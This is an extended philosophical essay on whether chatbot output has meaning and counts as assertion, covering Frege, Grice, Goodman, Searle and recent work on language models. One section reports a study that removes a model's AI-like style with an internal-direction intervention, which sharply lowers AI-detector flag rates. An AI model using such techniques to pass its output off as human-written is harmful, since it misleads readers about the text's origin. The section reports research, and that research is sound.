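# Style and meaning in fluent text: whether imitating correct assertion is asserting

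## Wording, content, force and correctness in a single sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. People assert things to share information, coordinate their plans and defend arguments, and philosophers, linguists and logicians have long tried to work out what the act consists in. Whether a machine could perform it is a fairly old question. Descartes found it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) observes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, appear to challenge his view. These programs write fluent and often correct prose, but people still disagree about whether prose that looks in every way like an informed statement says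 anything, whether anyone or anything asserts it, and how a reader could tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) points out that a person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone or practise pronunciation without asserting anything, and that ants that happened to spell it out in the sand would not be asserting anything either. Suppose the sentence comes from five sources. A geography teacher tells it to a class. An actor playing a geography teacher says it on stage. A sound engineer says it into a microphone to check the level, a parrot squawks it because its owner trained it to, and a chatbot prints it in reply to a user's question.

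### Form, style and content

Transcripts of what the five produced match letter for letter, and with some rehearsal the actor can match the teacher's intonation as well. They share the same *form*, which is everything a reader or listener can pick up from the surface of a text, including wording, grammar, layout and tone. People normally recognise an assertion by its form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties of assertion, such as the indicative mood, which let a competent speaker spot one, from the deep properties that make something an assertion. Either kind can be present without the other. The engineer's test has the surface properties of an assertion but isn't one, while a teacher who asks a doubtful pupil "Is N'Djamena not the capital of Chad?" may be asserting that it is.

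*Style* is how something is said, as opposed to what is said, as far as anyone can separate the two. The teacher could have told the class "Chad's capital? N'Djamena, of course" or, in the manner of a reference book, "The capital of the Republic of Chad is the city of N'Djamena." Frege, the logician behind much of this vocabulary, noticed that replacing "and" with "but" suggests a contrast without changing the conditions for truth. It is much less clear whether all of style works like that.

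*Content* is what a sentence says, and it determines the conditions under which the sentence is true. "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" is true if a certain city has a certain status in a certain country. The wording can change without changing those conditions. The city's original name was Fort-Lamy, according to the encyclopedia article *N'Djamena*. Since both names refer to the same place, "Fort-Lamy is the capital of Chad" is true in the same circumstances, though it would sound odd in a classroom today.

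Conversely, a sentence can be well formed and have no content. Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but meaningless, and it is easy to write nonsense that also sounds like a reference book. "N'Djamena is the administrative tense of Chad" reads like an almanac entry, but it is unclear what the world would have to be like for it to be true.

The parrot is a harder case. The English sentence has its content whoever utters it, but the parrot may only have made a noise that English speakers mistake for that sentence. In *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished making certain sounds, using the sounds as words of a language, and using those words with a definite sense and reference. The teacher does all three, while most people would probably say that the parrot only makes the sounds. Some philosophers,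 though, think that words can keep their reference through purely mechanical repetition, in which case the parrot's output may have some content.

### Force and assertion

The actor and the engineer both know English, understand the sentence, and may even know that it is true, but neither has told anyone where Chad's capital is. They differ from someone who asserts the sentence in *force*, which is what a speaker does with a sentence, such as asserting, asking, guessing or reciting it. Frege remarked, in an extract in *Some Frege Passages*, that an ordinary declarative sentence binds the thought and the assertion of its truth so closely that people often fail to distinguish them. He distinguished thinking a thought, which doesn't require judging it true, from judging, which is inwardly recognising its truth, and from asserting, which is communicating that recognition. C. S. Peirce similarly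 observed that people can affirm a proposition, deny it, doubt it, put it as a question or wish for it, and it remains the same proposition.

A sentence can lose its assertive force even when no one is acting. If the teacher says, "If N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, the ministries are probably there," the teacher asserts the whole conditional. Its first half has the same words and content as the earlier sentence, but the teacher leaves open which city is the capital.

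Adding words such as "I hereby assert that" or "It is true that" does not fix a sentence's force, because an actor can say those words too. Force depends partly on the circumstances in which the sentence is uttered. The short review *Austin on speech acts* quotes Austin's requirement that the speaker utter the words "seriously", which rules out joking and writing a poem. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who recites "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for its sound. "Seriously" is a vague word for such an important requirement, and much of the philosophy of assertion consists of attempts to replace it with something better.

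One popular replacement is that a speaker who asserts something *presents it as true*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty: guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some sense, and so does an obsolete label on a bottle. Something has to mark off the teacher from the label. The working definition here adds responsibility: *assertion* is putting a content forward as true and being answerable for it. Williams and Bayne list what answerability ordinarily involves. Listeners expect an asserter to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, to give reasons for it, not to contradict it in the next breath, and to withdraw it if it turns out to lack support. If a pupil objects that an atlas at home has Fort-Lamy, the teacher owes the pupil an explanation. If someone in the audience shouts the same objection at the actor, it merely interrupts the play.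 (Philosophers disagree about the standard that an asserter has to meet, with knowledge, truth, justification and belief as the main candidates.)

### Success, and three ways of missing it

The teacher's assertion can still go wrong. An assertion *succeeds* if it is true and is produced in a way that makes its truth no accident. Suppose that the teacher never learned the capitals of Africa and privately follows the rule of naming each country's largest city. N'Djamena is both the largest city in Chad and its capital, so the rule gives the right answer, and nothing in the lesson reveals the faulty method. The next week, the same rule leads the teacher to say, wrongly, that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. Millière and Buckner describe the same risk with language models, which can do well on a test and be "right for the wrong reasons", either because the test items were in the training text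 or because a superficial pattern happens to match the correct answers.

Philosophers disagree about how strict the "no accident" requirement should be. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) mentions a case that defenders of a knowledge standard use. Someone holds a ticket in a huge lottery and, before hearing the result, says "My lottery ticket lost." The statement is almost certainly true, yet it seems improper if the odds are the speaker's only evidence. A speaker who reasoned this way would nearly always be right, so this is not the kind of luck in the biggest-city case. If the intuition that the statement is improper is sound, a high rate of correct answers does not by itself entitle a speaker to assert each one. Many philosophers find the arguments for the knowledge standard unconvincing, so the case is weak evidence on its own.

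A text can therefore be flawless in form and still fail in three separate ways. It may have no content, like the line about the administrative tense. It may have content that nobody asserts, as with the engineer's test. Or somebody may assert the content but be wrong, or be right only by luck, as with the teacher's rule. Austin made a related distinction between faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, he held that a unit of speech, considered only as words with a sense and reference, is typically at fault for being vague, void or obscure, not for being false.

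The rest of this report keeps these failures apart because they call for different evidence and different repairs. Whether a text has content depends on how its words connect to the world or to one another. Whether anyone asserts it depends on the producer and the producer's relation to an audience. Whether it succeeds depends on the facts and on the method that led to the answer. Better training data might stop a chatbot from giving false answers, but it would not by itself supply a missing asserter. A missing asserter is not always a practical problem. Few people think a thermometer claims anything, but its reading is right for good reason, and people use it to decide what to wear.

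Ordinary talk about chatbots tends not to distinguish these failures. Williams and Bayne note that researchers who worry about models "hallucinating", or presenting falsehoods as facts, assume that some outputs present things as facts. This assumption places the fault in the third group. Someone who thinks the output has no content, or that nobody asserts it, needs another description of what went wrong.

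### How a language model comes to print the sentence

Of the five producers, the chatbot is the one whose workings need some explanation. It is a *text generator*, the general term here for a system that produces text, and its core is an artificial neural network: layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable numerical weight. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, or pretraining, developers run it over a vast collection of websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position *i* it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the ones before it:

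P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text becomes a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 per cent and about 4.6 for 1 per cent. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on any fact about Chad. If the training text mostly continues "The capital of Chad is" with "N'Djamena", the network learns to do so too, and if the text repeated an error, training would favour the error in the same way. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

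This stage yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Chad?", it may continue with another quiz question. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample prompts with good responses. They also ask people to rank or rate alternative answers, then adjust the model towards the kind people preferred. For tasks with checkable results, such as arithmetic or programming, a program can also compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests. How closely any of these signals follows correctness is a separate question.

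Training a chatbot to predict tokens does not settle whether it can mean or assert anything. Millière and Buckner call the conclusion that it only predicts tokens the redescription fallacy. That conclusion leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A student who crammed only to pass a geography exam may still have learned some geography. We would have to study the trained model to find out whether a language model has done something similar.

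Philosophers disagree about whether "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" means anything when a chatbot prints it. Some hold that words mean something only when a speaker intends to communicate by them, so the chatbot's sentence would be as meaningless as the ants'. Other sceptics argue that a system which learns from text alone never connects its words to the things they stand for. Externalists think that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of a name's use, so "N'Djamena" can name the city in a chatbot's output just as it did in the training text. Conceptual role theorists think meaning comes from the inferential links between concepts, which a model might learn from text.

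Whether chatbots make assertions is a separate dispute. Many philosophers say that an asserter needs beliefs, intentions or something to lose by being wrong, and that chatbots have none of these. An opposing view is that a system is an asserter if it imitates asserters well enough, including by defending and retracting its claims. On the proxy view, the assertion belongs to a person or company that speaks through the machine. Fictionalists say that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who makes claims. Williams and Bayne prefer a graded notion, *proto-assertion*, and compare the chatbot to a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today.

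## Whether style can be separated from meaning

If all style worked like using "but" in place of "and", a reader could remove the style from a chatbot's answer and check what remained. Frege thought much of language does work this way, but some literary critics and philosophers of art think the most interesting parts of style cannot be separated from meaning.

### Dogs and curs

In a short survey of his views from 1906, Frege called the part of a sentence's content that someone can accept as true or reject as false the thought, and the rest the *colouring* of the thought. His best-known example, from an 1897 manuscript quoted in Sander's *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (2019), is the pair "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night". Frege held that the two sentences express the same thought. "Cur" brings a scruffy animal to mind and conveys some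 contempt for it, but a listener learns nothing more about what happened in the night.

According to Sander, Frege is committed to saying that someone who calls a dog a "cur" hints at a low opinion of it without asserting that opinion. On this view, if the speaker secretly adores the dog, "The cur howled" is misleading but still true, provided that the dog howled. It is also logically equivalent to "The dog howled", so each sentence follows from the other. Not everyone would accept this equivalence. The philosopher David Kaplan claimed that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted" but not the other way round, presumably because "damn" adds something.

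On Sander's reading, colouring includes rhyme and rhythm as well as hints such as "but" and "unfortunately". It also includes choices by which a speaker doesn't normally communicate anything, such as saying "tu" rather than "vous" to an old friend in French. The speaker is following a social rule, and the friend already knows that they are friends.

Some of Frege's examples look wrong, at least in English translation. He named "walk", "stroll" and "saunter" as words that a poet can exchange without altering the thought. But a woman who is late and strides to the station has walked there but hasn't sauntered. The choice between these verbs can make a sentence false, so it isn't always obvious in advance which differences are mere colouring.

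Philosophers have also disagreed about whether colouring is private. Michael Dummett, an influential interpreter of Frege, thought Frege explained colouring by the mental images a word calls up, and objected that nobody could describe the different images that go with "and" and "but". Sander replies that Frege's most subjective remarks concern poetry, and that common usage connects "cur" with contempt. Sander's reading seems to fit the examples better. It also makes colouring public, so a person can learn it from other people's sentences, as a language model presumably can.

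### What the swapping test can show

Frege's distinction suggests a test, which is to replace only one expression in a sentence and see whether the truth value can change. Frege (1948), in *Sense and Reference*, the English translation of an 1892 essay, traces the idea to Leibniz, who counted things as the same if one can replace the other without loss of truth.

How much the test shows depends on which sentences we try it on. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, so replacing one with the other in "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" cannot make a true sentence false. But someone who doesn't know that they are the same planet might accept one sentence and reject the other. Frege concluded that the two expressions share a referent but differ in *sense*, which contains the way an expression presents its referent.

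By 1906 Frege had a stricter criterion for whole sentences. Two sentences express the same thought exactly when anyone who recognises either as true must immediately recognise the other as true. The active and passive forms of a sentence pass, because a reader can always go from one to the other without examining the particular case. "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" and "Fort-Lamy is the capital of Chad" fail, since a pupil could accept the first and deny the second. Two sentences can therefore have the same truth conditions and express different thoughts in Frege's sense.

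Belief reports seem to conflict with Frege's claim that "dog" and "cur" have the same sense. Frege noticed that after words such as "believes that", replacing an expression with another that has the same referent can change the sentence's truth value. He explained that words in this position refer to their usual senses, so a safe replacement must have the same sense. If "dog" and "cur" have the same sense, then "Anna believes that dogs are adorable" and "Anna believes that curs are adorable" should have the same truth value, but many people would hesitate to infer the second from the first. Sander, who credits the problem to earlier work by Mark Textor, notes that Frege seems to have to give up either his rule about belief reports or his claim about "cur".

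Frege has a fairly good reply for some sentences. If I report that Ben believes the cur was howling all night, the contempt in "cur" may be mine rather than Ben's, and the report could still be accurate about what he believes. "But" is harder to explain this way. As Sander points out, someone who says "Ben believes that Clara is poor but honest" is committed to Ben's seeing some contrast between poverty and honesty. If Ben sees none, the report seems to get his belief wrong, even though "but" adds nothing to the truth conditions of "Clara is poor but honest" when that sentence stands alone.

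The test can separate almost any two expressions, so we should be careful about how much we conclude from this. A child who thinks a fortnight is a month may seem to believe that school starts in a fortnight but not that it starts in fourteen days. Either "a fortnight" and "fourteen days" differ in meaning, or belief reports are sensitive to something besides meaning, such as the words the believer would use. The first option would leave very few synonyms. The second seems more plausible to me as an account of ordinary reports, but it is contested.

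### Whether style needs synonyms

On one traditional view, style depends on synonymy. The linguist Stephen Ullmann wrote in 1957 that there is no style unless a writer can choose between alternative forms of expression, and that synonymy "lies at the root of the whole problem". If no two wordings ever say the same thing, choosing between them always means choosing what to say, and style in Ullmann's sense does not exist.

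In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, the literary critic Cleanth Brooks gave a reason to think that this happens in poetry. One of his examples comes from Robert Browning. According to Shmoop's study guide *"A Serenade at the Villa" by Robert Browning*, the critic Yvor Winters had held that Browning's "So wore night" has the same rational meaning as "Thus night passed" but is better because of its connotations. Winters's view is close to what Frege says about dogs and curs. Brooks replied, as quoted in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*, that the two phrases share "the lowest common denominator of both" rather than the rational meaning of each. A critic who treats the paraphrase as the real content is judging the poem by something outside it.

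Brooks compares a poem's structure to that of a ballet or a play, where the conclusion comes out of a conflict and can't be separated from it. He thinks a true poem is an experience and not merely a statement about one. This is persuasive for Browning, but harder to apply to a sentence about Chad's capital, where the lowest common denominator is usually all the reader wants. Frege could accept much of Brooks's view. He never said that the thought is all of a sentence's content, and he remarked that what doesn't matter to a logician may be exactly what matters to someone interested in the beauty of language. Much of the dispute is about which part of the content should be called the meaning.

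The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *The Status of Style* (1975), attacks Ullmann's view on different grounds. Goodman doubts that any two terms have exactly the same meaning, but he doesn't think this abolishes style. He argues that style and subject are distinct as long as they can vary independently. People can say nearly the same thing in very different ways, and a historian can write about very different centuries in much the same style.

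Goodman also argues that some features of style are features of what the writer says. Suppose that one historian of the Renaissance writes about battles and another writes about the arts, in sentences that are equally long and equally Latinate. Goodman thinks that their histories still differ in style, because they differ in what they say. He reconciles this with the idea that style is a way of saying something by pointing out that writing about battles is a way of writing about the Renaissance, though not a way of writing about battles. Whether a choice counts as manner or subject matter therefore depends on which subject we have in mind.

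Goodman defines style as those features of a work's symbolic functioning that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. By symbolic functioning he means what the work says, expresses and *exemplifies*, as a tailor's swatch serves as a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size. The definition excludes some features that would identify an author. If an unusual share of the second words in a novelist's sentences began with consonants, a statistician could use this to pick out the novels, but Goodman denies that it would be part of their style, because the novels would not exemplify it.

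By contrast, Goodman reports, E. D. Hirsch accepted that style depends on there being different ways of saying exactly the same thing, and set out to define and defend synonymy in "Stylistics and Synonymity". A defender of synonymy can reasonably look at what people say on particular occasions instead of at words in general. A doctor who tells a patient "You've had a heart attack" and tells a colleague "She's had a myocardial infarction" has plausibly made the same claim twice, even though the two terms would have different effects in a love song.

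*Goodman on the concept of style* (2000) keeps the contrast between how and what in another reply, but describes what an activity does more abstractly than how it does it, much as "writing about the Renaissance" is more abstract than "writing about battles". It also objects that Goodman's notion of symbolic functioning is broad enough to give natural objects a style. Goodman partly accepts this, giving the example of a sunrise "in Mandalay style", though he suggests restricting the term to works, performances and objects of art.

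Goodman's argument still allows a weaker but usable separation of style from meaning in informative prose, because we can often change a claim's wording without changing its truth conditions. But we can't assume this holds for everything a reader would call style, since a writer's characteristic choice of facts, examples and qualifications is also part of the text's content.

### Removing the style of a chatbot

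Chatbots share a recognizable writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe it as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and very regular structure. They asked whether post-training produces this style and whether they could remove it by intervening inside a model.

They took openings from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. A base model and its post-trained counterpart each continued the same opening, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the length of the human original. Their first measure was verbatim overlap with a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word position *i* in a text of *N* words, let ℓᵢ be the length of the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the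 collection. The overlap score is the average:

ρ = (1/N) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N)

Human text scored highest in all five domains, base models came second, and post-trained models came last. The second measure was how often automatic detectors classified a text as AI-written. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the evaluation, flagged 98.5 per cent of post-trained outputs and 9.2 per cent of base outputs. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Since a machine wrote both sets, most of what these detectors pick up can't be machine authorship itself.

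The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the base models received raw text to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat-style prompt. When three pairs of models received the same raw text, the post-trained models' detection rates were still higher by about 31, 51 and 90 percentage points. Prompt format seems to explain some of the difference, but not most of it in every pair.

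To find the style inside a model, Anand and colleagues looked at its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They averaged these numbers over the text that each model generated, subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction *v*. While the post-trained model wrote, they removed the part of each internal state *x* that lay along that direction:

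x′ = x − α(x · v)v

α sets the strength of the removal and is normally 1. They chose the layer whose direction lowered Pangram's detection rate most on 25 examples, then tested it on 500 new ones.

In seven of the eleven models, the share of outputs that Pangram flagged fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points. In two others, Tulu-3-8B-RLVR and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it fell by 6 points or less, so the method doesn't work for every post-training recipe. The researchers also tried removing random directions from four models. The best of five random directions lowered the share by at most 1.6 points, while the chosen direction lowered it by roughly 70 to 99 points.

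Removing the style left much of the rest intact. As judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the altered models to the base models about 95 per cent of the time for relevance and 66 per cent for fluency, counting ties as half. It rated the unaltered post-trained models somewhat higher than the altered ones on both. In a small check of 60 comparisons, people found a gap between the altered and unaltered models in fluency but not in relevance. Some altered texts lost detail or argumentative polish, and stronger removal did more damage. Anand and colleagues accept that the direction isn't purely stylistic.

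This is decent evidence that much of a recognisable style can be removed without changing the topic. It is weaker evidence that the content stays the same, because the altered model writes a new continuation rather than a paraphrase of the old one, and a relevant, fluent continuation can make different claims. The detector may also not be measuring style in Goodman's sense, since it could rely on regularities that no reader would notice, like the novelist's consonants.

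*Text style transfer* is the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, so researchers have to check whether the content has stayed the same. They commonly use a classifier to check the new style, then compare the rewrite with the original, or with a human rewrite, by counting shared words or measuring the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. Both comparisons can mislead. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share nearly all their words, whereas "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share none. Some experiments have treated the sentiment of a review as its style, so a successful system turns "The soup was delicious" into "The soup was awful", which is a different claim.

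A better check is whether each text follows from the other, which is roughly Frege's 1906 criterion. A program that judges entailment can run this check on thousands of pairs, but it makes mistakes, and human raters still have to decide the difficult cases. Some of the most difficult involve hedges and claims about evidence.

### One medical claim in four versions

Consider a claim that might appear in a chatbot's answer to someone with a cold:

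- Plain: "Zinc lozenges shorten colds."
- Hedged: "Zinc lozenges may shorten colds."
- With studies: "Studies show that zinc lozenges shorten colds."
- Journal prose: "Oral zinc lozenges significantly reduce the duration of acute viral upper respiratory tract infections."

Whether or not the plain claim is true, the question here is whether each departure from it changes only the tone, the truth conditions, or the force.

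The journal version has the clearest examples of wording that changes only the tone. "Reduce the duration of" means "shorten", and "oral" adds nothing, since people take lozenges by mouth anyway. The long medical phrase can change the meaning, because on a broad reading it also covers illnesses such as viral laryngitis. If the lozenges work for colds but not for laryngitis, the journal version is false on that reading even though the plain claim is true.

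"Significantly" also changes the truth conditions. To most people it means "by a lot", but in a journal it usually means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the lozenges had no effect. In a large enough trial, lozenges that shorten colds by an hour could be significant in the journal's sense. A patient who reads the word in the ordinary sense would then wrongly believe that the lozenges shorten colds by a lot.

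Adding "may" to "Zinc lozenges shorten colds" changes both its truth conditions and its force. On its most natural reading, "Zinc lozenges may shorten colds" can be true even if the lozenges do nothing, as long as the available evidence leaves the question open. "May" also keeps its meaning in "If zinc lozenges may shorten colds, someone should run a trial", where nobody is asserting the first half, so it can't affect force alone. But a doctor who says "may" to a patient also commits to less, and the patient has less reason to complain if the cold drags on. "Zinc lozenges shorten colds, at a guess" changes only the force, since the speaker offers the same content as the plain version but as a guess.

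"Studies show" adds a second claim. Frege argues that a sentence containing a similar expression, such as "it is known that", expresses two thoughts, one of which is the thought in the subordinate clause. On this model, the third version is true only if the lozenges shorten colds and studies have shown it. If nobody has studied them, the sentence is false even if they work. "Studies suggest" differs because studies can suggest something false. The third version still has the force of an assertion, but the writer is now also answerable for the claim about studies, and a reader can reasonably ask which ones.

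People sometimes say "studies show" as little more than filler. Frege admitted that it can be unclear whether a side-thought belongs to a sentence's sense or only accompanies it, and he added in a footnote that this may matter for whether an assertion is a lie.

The same doubt arises about journal prose as a whole. If a writer removes "significantly" and uses the medical name for the same illness, the sentence has the same truth conditions as the plain version, but many readers will still think the writer has read the trials. On Frege's account, the writer has at most hinted at having read them. Picardi (2007), in *On Sense, Tone, and Accompanying Thoughts*, argues that tone can contribute to what a speaker asserts, depending on the circumstances. If she is right, a writer might claim expertise by using this wording in a hospital leaflet but not by using it in a parody.

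On either account, a writer can use style to misrepresent how well supported a text is. Sometimes this makes a sentence false, as when someone writes "studies show" and there are no studies. A fact-checker can catch this by looking for the studies. At other times every sentence is true, and the register alone suggests evidence that the writer doesn't have. Markers of evidence imply that a claim isn't true just by luck, even when it is.

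Hedges can make a well-established claim sound doubtful. A patient can learn something from a careful doctor's "may" because the doctor leaves it out when the evidence is strong. If post-training gives a chatbot a general habit of hedging, or of sounding polished because graders reward polish, readers will learn much less from its "may" or its journal-style prose about the evidence for any particular claim.

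## The view that output without a speaker's intentions means nothing

Some philosophers and linguists think a chatbot's sentences have no content, because nobody means anything by what a language model prints. If they are right, there is no point in asking whether "may" changes the content of a chatbot's medical claim or only its tone.

### Grice on what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced most of the concepts this view relies on in "Meaning" (1957). He first set aside what he called natural meaning, as in "Those spots mean measles". That sentence is true if the spots are a sign of measles, and nobody has to intend anything by them. When a doctor tells a parent "It's measles", the doctor means something in a different way, which Grice tried to explain by what the doctor wants the parent to think and how the doctor expects this to come about.

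In the version he gave in 1969, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending that some audience should:

1. respond in a particular way, for example by coming to believe that the child has measles;
2. recognise that the speaker intends this response; and
3. respond in this way on the basis of that recognition.

The sound engineer testing a microphone doesn't satisfy the first clause, since the engineer doesn't want anyone to believe anything about Chad. The second clause excludes hidden manipulation. In one of Grice's examples, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The plan works only if the detective doesn't notice that anybody wanted him to form this belief.

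Grice supported the third clause with the story of Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. Herod openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions. Grice concluded that Herod doesn't mean, in the relevant sense, that John is dead. Not everyone shares this intuition. The first clause also has a problem, because a pupil who writes "N'Djamena" in an exam isn't trying to inform the examiner of Chad's capital. Grice amended the clause so that the speaker need only intend the audience to think that the speaker believes the claim.

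Grice's analysis concerns *speaker meaning*, or what a person means by some words, as opposed to *sentence meaning*, which is what the words mean in the language. Grice hoped to explain sentence meaning through what speakers regularly mean. But even if he was right, it doesn't follow that a chatbot's output is meaningless. If a language model has no intentions, it doesn't mean anything by "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", but the sentence could still have its ordinary English meaning, which other people's intentions established long ago. Anyone who claims the output is meaningless has to explain why a particular string of marks has its English meaning only when its producer has the right intentions.

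### An ant, a room and an octopus

Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expected most people to agree, after a little thought, that the ant hasn't depicted Churchill. It has never seen him and did not intend to draw him. It would not have referred to him even if the line had spelled out his name.

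Reproducing the shape of a word is therefore not enough for using it meaningfully, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) examines whether language models belong with the ant and the parrot. The ant seems a poor match in one respect, because its trail resembles Churchill by coincidence, whereas a chatbot prints "N'Djamena" because people who knew about Chad wrote the name in thousands of documents. If Chad had a different capital, the chatbot would probably print a different name, but the ant would crawl the same way. So the ant example shows that resemblance is not enough for meaning, but it tells us little about systems whose output resembles ours for a reason.

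John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is about understanding. Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook, receiving questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and a computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word, but this persuaded few supporters of the reply. His conclusion leaves open whether the answers mean anything, and a Chinese reader could still learn something from them.

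Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought these worries to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never observed the islands and doesn't know English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. But Bender and Koller think the octopus won't know how to respond when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it works for B, or when A, armed only with some sticks, begs for help against an angry bear.

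They define meaning as a relation *M* that pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* that people can use it to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, which are about something outside language. Understanding an expression *e* on some occasion means working out the intent *i* from it. The training data contain expressions, but not intents or the things intents are about. Bender and Koller hold that expressions alone don't carry enough signal for a learner to work out how they relate to anything outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

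The premise about the signal needs more support than the definition gives it. People choose their words because of what they want to convey, so the words carry some information about it. Whether they carry enough seems to be at least partly an empirical question. The bear example now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller have a reply, because they already said that it was A who made sense of the octopus's small talk. They also limited their claim to training on form alone and allowed that other kinds of data might change the result, and many chatbots now also learn from images.

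### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Whereas the octopus argument concerns what a system can learn, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue directly about the output:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes, even implicit ones.
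3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the need for intentions with examples about a speaker called Sita. In one, she sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that judgment is right, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the other interpretation was the only reasonable one for her audience.

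Other context-dependent expressions also seem to need a speaker's intentions to settle what they mean. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", it is natural to read "she" as Maya. If we add that Sita has poor eyesight and can only see distant things with her red glasses on, it becomes natural to read "she" as Sita. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that when nobody intends a particular reading, there is no fact about what these sentences mean.

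Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need a general argument, because "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" has little ambiguity for an intention to resolve. Marks and sounds get their meanings only from conventions, which are arbitrary and vary between communities, so something has to connect an utterance with one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" may concern a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. Her intention is constrained, since she can't expect an audience in Toronto to think of a car. But according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her intentions must select some set of conventions before any of her words, ambiguous or not, can have a standing meaning.

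This could make speaking sound too intellectual, since small children talk well without any concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in having concepts that correspond to English words and model what those words contribute to the truth of sentences. Her implicit intention consists in the connection between a thought and her speech. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she is talking about the animal.

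The examples make a good case that a speaker's intention can override the context, but they leave open whether something else could select a reading when there is no intention. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. But when they discuss "tall", they set aside cases where the output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. If a user's question can supply the comparison class for "tall", it's unclear why it couldn't also supply the sense of "bat".

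Even if nothing selects a reading, an expression with two candidate meanings differs from one with none. "A bat is stuck in the window" gives a reader two definite situations to consider, while "N'Djamena is the administrative tense of Chad" gives none. The view therefore depends on the general argument, and in particular on the assumption that only the producer's own attitudes can connect an output to the conventions of English. Externalists usually deny this, as do Stone and Stojnić (2026) in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, who think an output can be meaningful even if the system that produced it has no mental states.

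### Whether a language model has implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit attitudes about meaning. One is that tokens often don't coincide with units of meaning. For example, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that dividing text this way discards information that a system would need to interpret it. This looks like a weak reason, because the network could recombine the pieces later, just as a listener has to assemble words from sounds that mean nothing individually.

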